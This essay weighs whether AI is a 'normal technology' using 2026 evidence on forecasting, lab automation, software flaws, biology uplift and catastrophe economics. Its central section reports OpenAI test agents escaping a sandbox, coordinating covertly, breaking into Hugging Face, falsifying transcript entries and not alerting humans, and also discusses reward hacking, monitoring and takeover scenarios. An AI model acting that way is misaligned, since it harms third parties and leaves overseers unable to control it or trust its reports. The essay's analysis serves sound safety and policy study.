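Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about changes that take decades, but they made one prediction we can already test. In April 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident that it would not outperform teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They reasoned that such events depend so much on chance that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong, and that good human forecasters are already almost as accurate as possible.

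In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, as Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The result shows that the best AI systems can beat every person who enters a public contest, but they may still lose to a trained team, because a team's combined forecast is usually better than those of most of its members. Luck can also affect the results of a single tournament, particularly the top places.

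A separate Metaculus comparison comes closer to the prediction. It compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, down from 20 points a year earlier.

The prediction has narrowly survived, since bots have caught up with professional teams but have not outperformed them. The questions, however, were not limited to geopolitics. Two close results in a row are what we would expect if both sides had reached the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor described, but two seasons are too few to establish such a limit, and the bots closed a large gap in a single year. If bots pull clearly ahead of professional teams on geopolitical questions over several seasons,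 the prediction will have failed, and the evidence for a natural limit near human performance will be weaker.

Bots that only match professional forecasters would still matter in practice, because a government can afford to consult ten forecasters about a few important questions but could ask bots about thousands.

### Laboratories as their own first customers

AI companies face few of the delays that hold back hospitals, and they have adopted their own agents very quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September. This is a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Long reported that until June, OpenAI's research agents had run for less time than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for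 every human workday, and by October each researcher's agents averaged 5.7 workdays a day. OpenAI's researchers changed how they worked in less than a year, whereas factory owners took decades to reorganise around the electric motor.

Running time is a poor measure of progress, though. The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". Only a small share of the agents' work involved deciding what to work on. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the new bottleneck.

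Narayanan and Kapoor had given another reason to expect this. They cited a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. Agents that produce many competent experiments could make that problem worse. But there are already signs that agents do more than routine work. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's staff credited people, but they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

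The most direct evidence about the effect on research comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company data. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly stop a further acceleration. Cotra, a forecaster, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A simple extrapolation from there would lead to superintelligence within a year.

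There is some reason to doubt that AI assistance did so much. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. To make it go 1.9 times as fast, Claude would have had to do about 47 percent of the work instantly. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, which may make up the difference, but nobody outside the company can check how much it helps.

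nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. At that time, agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. It may simply have benefited from the same kind of training later. If so, each company has had one jump in speed, and extrapolating from Anthropic's would be a mistake.

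Laboratories have clearly avoided the usual delays in adopting AI, but it is uncertain whether they have also escaped the usual limits on research. AI's share of the work has so far grown gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, in the sense that it did not jump on any single day. But the growth was fast, from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

### What would settle the question

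Some future measurements would favour one view much more than the other:

| Measurement | Favours AI as a normal technology | Favours AI as an abnormal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours in which people use AI | Grows slowly even as models improve | Jumps in many occupations within a year or two |
| Tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time in real work | Remain short | Lengthen as fast as METR's horizons |
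| Speed of AI research | Settles at around twice the old rate | Rises again with each new model |
| Choice of research directions | People still make most of the important choices | Agents choose well without help |
| Geopolitical forecasting | Bots and professional teams stay level | Bots lead clearly for several seasons |

Anyone with the money can survey workers or run a forecasting contest, but information about research inside laboratories is much harder to get because the companies decide what to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and wants Anthropic to publish figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

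## Have AI systems shown dangers that ordinary software lacks?

To show that AI is more than ordinary software in the dangers it poses, the evidence would have to reveal a harm that ordinary software doesn't cause, or a familiar harm that AI makes much easier to cause. Rapid improvement isn't enough, because a technology can improve quickly without becoming dangerous. Evidence that AI has caused harm isn't enough either, because ordinary software has also caused plenty. Neither CrowdStrike's faulty update nor the NotPetya attack involved a language model. The most useful evidence so far comes from a break-in by OpenAI's own agents, the search for flaws in software, and experiments in which beginners tried laboratory biology with AI's help.

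### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but the company didn't know which model they ran on or who was behind them. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent is given a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and switched off some safeguards to find out the most its models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Nearly all the others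 ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble had started two months earlier. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note asking for the file in a store of software packages that many agents shared. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the store turned into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. The company then missed several signs:

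- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that someone had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI replaced the store and blocked the routes the agents had used, but the managers in charge of security incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

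By the end of 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and found another way to reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found publicly exposed, working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and the next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

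OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

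Much of the attack ended by luck early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process shut them down unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI knew nothing of this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It made the connection only on 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face, while investigating an alert about a separate intrusion into its own computers.

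The damage was small compared with CrowdStrike or NotPetya. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. They also misused an account at another company and a customer's application on a cloud service. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

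### What the agents were trying to do

Models like these work through problems in writing, and developers call this text a *chain of thought*. The investigators based their conclusions about motive on about 1,300 transcripts that included it. Those conclusions describe the reasons the agents wrote down, but other factors may also have influenced the agents' behaviour.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not pass in the intended way kept looking for other ways to pass.

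Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead they spent days trying to fool the supposed scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

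OpenAI's report puts more weight on the theft of solutions, but the two accounts differ less than they seem to. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 cited solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most cited both. About 60 percent seemed to be mainly after the scorer and about 30 percent mainly after solutions or transcripts. These figures are rough because an AI model did the sorting and the investigators didn't check it closely.

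Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Even so, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused. Another blocked a plan to email a stranger asking for access to data, because it considered this social engineering. But the same agent had found the exposed credentials and posted them for the others. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, but none of them did.

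Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, where the recorded command or result differed from the actual one. The false entries that investigators found were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but a person reading those transcripts would have seen the same false entries.

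### A new kind of failure or a badly run test

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack far more severe than any earlier publicly documented case of misalignment. In a typical incident six months before, a single agent edited a test so that its program would pass. In the July attack, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, and the work continued after individual agents had stopped running. Cotra writes that this feels like more than half the distance from those earlier incidents to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to run a secret operation inside an AI company. If newer models joined it and the company handed over more of its work to AI, the agents might end up in control of the company.

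Nobody can measure how close a takeover is, and this scenario requires agents that hide from people for months. The agents in July barely tried to hide. Cotra admits this, but thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a scorer. Their success at falsifying records makes that plausible, but it is still a guess about what they would have done in other circumstances, a question OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out of the inquiry.

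Security specialists have been less impressed. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers, complains of inflated claims and says security managers should be alarmed, but not for the reasons OpenAI gives. Much of OpenAI's report supports this view. OpenAI had given many agents the same password to the package store. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a test full of tasks they couldn't solve, and it resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over the store. Hugging Face had left two ways for an uploaded dataset to run commands on its servers. A human intruder could have exploited all of these weaknesses.

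Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped the agents. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Preliminary experiments after the attack suggest that such break-ins could be more than a hundred times rarer when the models have the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI has an interest in saying that it has fixed the problem, and it is easier to design a monitor that catches an attack after studying it. But OpenAI would not have needed a better monitor if it had stopped the test on 27 June.

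Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they then found other copies of themselves, divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face in order to pass a test. No programmer had written that attack, and no criminal had ordered it. A payroll program on a badly secured network may leak data or let an intruder in, but it doesn't attack another company on its own.

OpenAI's review of the main model's training is better evidence of something new than the number of agents. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page it was using offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. Such probing became more common during one training run, but OpenAI discovered the trend only when it reviewed the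 training after the break-in. A programmer can read payroll software's code to find out why it does something, whereas OpenAI had been encouraging this behaviour for weeks without knowing it. The general problem was no surprise, since AI researchers have written for a decade about *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way that its designers didn't intend.

The incident also undermines the advice to test a product before using it, because the test itself harmed a company that had no part in it. Tracing the harm took some luck too, because it depended on help that an anonymous attacker would not have given. OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts, and the two companies compared credentials and found that they had been investigating the same intruder.

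Readers can fairly question how far to trust the investigation, because OpenAI chose the dates, allowed seven questions and could remove any information that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. They could not run the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that an inquiry is not independent if its subject can edit the report. One wanted the kind of access that American air accident investigators have.

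The investigators were not paid, but they had free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They stated that they had noted any important removals by OpenAI. Reports from OpenAI and Hugging Face also confirm the main course of events. The agents' written reasons and the extent of their cooperation are less certain.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic had described cases in which its agents left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

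### More flaws than people can repair

An AI-assisted system at Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed the attack in hours, which the company says would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, which required showing them the attackers' commands. The models' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI that it could run on its own machines. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that models trained to refuse anything useful to an attacker would also fail defenders, as happened here during an emergency.

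OpenAI concludes that companies should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that the attention of a few people limits its size. Human hackers would lose time and patience if their attempts kept failing, but a few hundred agents can easily try again, and only some of their attempts need to work. OpenAI expects criminals to start using such groups of agents deliberately.

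AI has also increased the number of security flaws in software, or at least the number people know about. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article from the French technology site Clubic, reported in November that the 2026 total had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

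The steady share may sound reassuring, but it applies to a much larger total:

| Year | Recorded flaws | Exploited at 1.4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Fewer than 50,000 | Fewer than 700 |
| 2026, to mid-November | More than 100,000 | More than 1,400 |

Attackers would therefore be exploiting about twice as many flaws as the year before. The exploited share didn't fall as the total rose, which suggests that the new flaws are about as useful to attackers as the old ones. If AI were mostly finding trivial bugs, the share should have fallen. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers will have had little time to use flaws that researchers recorded in the autumn.

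A doubling in the number of exploited flaws need not double the damage, because one flaw in a program that every bank uses can matter more than a hundred flaws in obscure ones. Most of these flaws were probably there before anyone recorded them, so the increase doesn't show that software became twice as bad in a year. Software becomes safer when defenders find a flaw and repair it, so the balance between attack and defence depends a great deal on how quickly they repair the flaws that are found.

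Large companies can speed up their repairs. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, by the news site Krebs on Security. But volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that other software depends on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review, again by VulnCheck, of the public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The list marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, so about 4 percent were marked as fixed. The true figure may be higher, since a maintainer can repair a flaw without anyone updating the list.

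Suppose an AI system sends a small project 50 genuine bug reports a month and its volunteers can deal with 20. The backlog grows by 30 a month, and AI that finds more bugs will make it grow faster unless somebody also helps fix them. AI can write patches too, but a maintainer still has to check that a patch doesn't break something else. Customers also have to install patches, which some of NotPetya's victims had failed to do.

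People have found, sold, exploited and patched software flaws for decades, so this is not a new type of harm. But AI has made flaws much easier to find, and attackers can exploit them sooner than defenders can fix them. This is a difficulty for the view of AI as a normal technology, in which hospitals and banks are expected to change slowly. Slow change protects employees from sudden upheaval, but it also leaves old software unpatched. Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend investing in resilience, for example by paying for repairs to open-source software. That is a good answer, though the 4,866 outstanding reports suggest that investment is still too low.

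### Trials of AI as a biology teacher

Many people worry more about AI helping someone engineer a disease than about AI helping hackers, because a disease could kill far more people than a computer virus. Language models can answer many biology questions and do better than experts on some tests. But books and websites also contain a lot of biology, so the useful comparison is between a beginner with AI and a beginner with only the internet.

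Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made that comparison in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant belonged to.

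Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, but that difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

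Only nine people finished, so the trial could not detect even a fairly large effect on completion. The 95 percent confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more participants in the AI group than in the internet group reached 21 of them. These results suggest a modest benefit and make a huge one unlikely, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

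Participants' experience was consistent with the measured results. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong materials or genetic sequences for a harder task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

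AI's benefit to novices looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, none involving laboratory work. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies measured different things, so their multiples are not strictly comparable, but together they suggest that AI improves beginners' knowledge of what to do much more than their ability to carry it out. Laboratory work depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, the hands-on skill that Kapoor and Narayanan count among the obstacles to making a pathogen.

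As of December 2026, the laboratory trial offers little reassurance. The models it tested are well over a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Its participants were beginners working alone for eight weeks, while a serious group might include a trained biologist and keep trying for years. The average result among students is also a poor guide to what a rare person with unusual skill and a wish to kill could do, and such people matter most for the risk of catastrophe. On the other hand, the participants did not have to obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, as a criminal would.

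The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, is similarly cautious. It notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, which is weaker than finding evidence that they would. The report also says it is hard to judge how far practical obstacles still hold novices back. On hacking, it found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI, but it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It described early signs of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, though not at a level that would let it do so. The report came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, which is at least a reason to revisit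 this last judgement.

### Four years without a catastrophe

AI agents have failed in a way that ordinary software does not, and AI has made human attackers more capable. But four years after the release of ChatGPT, no AI system has caused a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have used one to cause mass death. Sceptics sometimes treat this record as evidence that the danger is small.

How much it proves depends on how likely a catastrophe was in the first place. If the chance each year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through four years without one is (1 − p)⁴:

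| Chance of a catastrophe each year | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.6 percent |
| 1 percent | 96 percent |
| 10 percent | 66 percent |
| 50 percent | 6 percent |

Four years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 50 percent. They hardly help to distinguish a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, because four such years would be very likely in either case. Yet the second risk is ten times the first, and a government might reasonably treat the two very differently.

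The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year. The chatbots of 2023 couldn't have organised an attack on another company, so their good record has little bearing on the agents of 2026. Systems that can organise such an attack have existed for only months. Even if they carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe a year, there would be about a 95 percent chance of getting through the first six months without one.

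The record so far doesn't support people who expect a catastrophe either. Each year without one should lower their estimate of the risk slightly, unless they can point to something that has raised the danger in the meantime. The Hugging Face attack may qualify, but it was a single incident that did limited harm. Smaller failures happen more often than disasters, so counting them can reveal a trend much sooner. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

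## How much should a small chance of catastrophe count?

A government has to decide how much to spend on safety even when it doesn't know how likely a catastrophe is. The usual way to compare dangers is to multiply the chance of each one happening in a given year by the damage it would do. The result is the *expected loss*, the average damage per year over a very long time.

Suppose a software outage has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year and would cost $5 billion, a little less than CrowdStrike's faulty update cost large American companies. Its expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. Suppose also that a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any year and would kill 10 million people.

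To compare the two, we need to put a monetary value on deaths. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that American government agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. Such figures reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, the pandemic would do $100 trillion of damage. Its expected loss is $100 billion a year, 200 times that of the outage.

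Nobody knows the real probability, though, and the answer changes in proportion to it:

| Yearly chance of 10 million deaths | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 0.001 percent | $1 billion |
| 0.01 percent | $10 billion |
| 0.1 percent | $100 billion |
| 1 percent | $1 trillion |

In the first row the pandemic is as serious as two outages, and in the last it is as serious as 2,000.

How much a government should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, as well as on the expected loss. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, a $20 billion programme that halves it saves $50 billion a year in expectation and is worth the cost. A programme with the same budget that reduces the chance by only a tenth saves $10 billion, which is less than it costs.

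### Losses too large for any company to pay

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can lose. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most 1 percent of a $100 trillion loss. Its shareholders would lose their investment, but the law doesn't normally make them pay more.

This affects the company's behaviour long before any disaster. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the company's own expected loss is $1 billion, while society's is $100 billion. A safety measure that cost $5 billion a year and removed the whole risk would be well worth the money for society but not for the company. Larger fines wouldn't change this, because a bankrupt company can't pay them. Insurance would add some money, but insurers also cap what they pay. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention two more weaknesses of liability: the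 cause of the harm can be hard to establish, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful technology.

A government could instead charge the company in advance. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) derives a tax on the use of a risky technology, equal to the expected damage that the user would not bear. In the invented example, that tax comes to $99 billion a year. If the chance is really 0.001 percent, it comes to $0.99 billion. It would be hard to persuade a legislature to pass a tax that might be a hundred times too high.

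### When the worst cases dominate

Multiplying one probability by one loss also leaves out losses of other sizes that the technology might cause. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 10 percent chance of happening in a year, and each tenfold increase in size makes a loss ten times less likely. A $10 billion loss then has a 1 percent chance and a $100 billion loss a 0.1 percent chance. Each size adds $0.1 billion to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as long as larger losses are possible. If each tenfold increase makes a loss only five times less likely, each size adds twice as much as the one before, and the largest disasters account for most of the total.

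Such a distribution has a *fat tail*. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve of people's heights, extreme cases become rare so quickly that a forecaster can ignore them. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat if the probability falls more slowly than exponentially. He argues that ignorance about a distribution fattens its tail. Forecasters could calculate how rare the extremes are if they knew exactly how wide a bell curve was. When they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, they must allow for the possibility that the curve is wider than it looks, because extreme events are too rare to reveal its true width.

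Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns how much a society should give up now to guarantee slightly more in the future. Worse disasters are less likely, but an extra bit of food or shelter is far more valuable to their survivors. If the probability of disasters has a "fat tail", meaning that it falls slowly as they get worse, the value of that extra bit rises faster than the probability falls. There is then no limit to what the society should give up, unless something limits the possible loss.

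Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally. He removes it by assuming that consumption can't fall below a certain floor. With a commonly used level of risk aversion, the floor is

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

where D is the floor as a share of today's consumption, and λ is the value of avoiding ruin as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. For an individual life, λ is roughly 100, so the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the floor is about 0.1 percent. An honest calculation would therefore have to include futures in which people lose 99 percent or more of what they consume, and its result would depend on a value that nobody knows how to set.

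He makes an exception for cases where people know in advance that the total damage is limited. Ordinary business software fits this exception. If an analyst gets the probability of an outage wrong by a factor of two, the expected loss is wrong by the same factor, which a company can tolerate. If the damage has no known limit, an analyst who leaves out the worst cases as "too speculative" may be leaving out most of the risk.

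It is less clear that the theorem applies to AI. The climate economist William Nordhaus points out that it holds only when tails are fat and risk aversion is strong. Weitzman could draw on 22 published studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and he still called his probabilities of extreme warming "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Researchers have no comparable body of measurements for AI. The benefits of AI might also have a fat tail, so a case for caution that counts only the extreme losses is incomplete.

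### Waiting and learning

A government that waits may find out how dangerous a technology is. Waiting is most valuable when people can't give up the technology once they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

Their model has an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each quiet year makes it less likely that a disaster is coming at all. If p₀ is the initial probability and λ now stands for the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, the probability after t quiet years is

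p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Four years without a disaster lower the chance only to 17 percent. After 20 such years it is about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. The sectors that could do the least damage should go first. In one calculation, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, and under the best plan the new technology reaches every sector in about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, that takes almost 60 years.

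Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so rapid improvement also makes a disaster worse. And if the long-run gains are huge, a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with the benefits, faster improvement justifies faster adoption, so the model gives no reason to delay AI for payroll.

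One reason to restrict some uses of AI is that a company that bears only part of the damage will adopt it too early. The most dangerous sectors may be the first to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms, which could profit from AI disinformation that damaged democracy. A single tax on all AI use can't correct this order. A government could instead let low-risk sectors choose freely and keep AI out of high-risk ones until it seems safe.

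The 40 and 60 years are results from a model, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, so their results rest on the same kind of guess as the invented example. They also assume that society learns equally fast however widely people use the technology. If people discover most harms by using AI, and can stop using it, early adoption in a few sectors could be safer. The model also leaves out accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

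### Trading survival for growth

Delay has a price if AI would make people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. The society should keep using AI until

v(c\*) = g / δ

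Here v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, and c\* is the level of consumption at which to stop. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and need extra money less.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Then g/δ is 10, and people should use AI until a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, written γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer:

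| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ is 5. That is below 6, so the society should not use AI at all in any of these cases. Jones says the two probabilities are "completely made up". Raising the chance from 1 to 2 percent changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none, and experts disagree by much more than one percentage point.

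In the second model, society faces the risk once, when it adopts AI. If γ is 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth. Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent, since people can enjoy only so much of it. If AI also halved the death rate, however, the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth would rise to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and they compensate directly for a risk of death. Amodei's hope that AI will cure diseases is therefore a stronger argument for accepting risk than the prospect of more wealth.

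Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. The models also don't show the conflict over who decides how much risk to take. Poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so they might reasonably accept more risk, but the same choice applies to everyone.

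In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of a year's output. If a person's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of output per person. The main example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Even when Jones gives no weight to future generations, the best policy in this example is to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year.

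That is an enormous sum, and it depends heavily on the assumed risk. With a risk of 0.5 percent, the best share to spend is 8.3 percent of output. At 0.1 percent it is zero, because even the first dollar would buy too little safety. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent, and varied other assumptions. The average answer was 8.1 percent of output, but in a third of the simulations the right amount to spend was nothing. A government can't use the average as a budget unless it accepts the range of risks that Jones chose.

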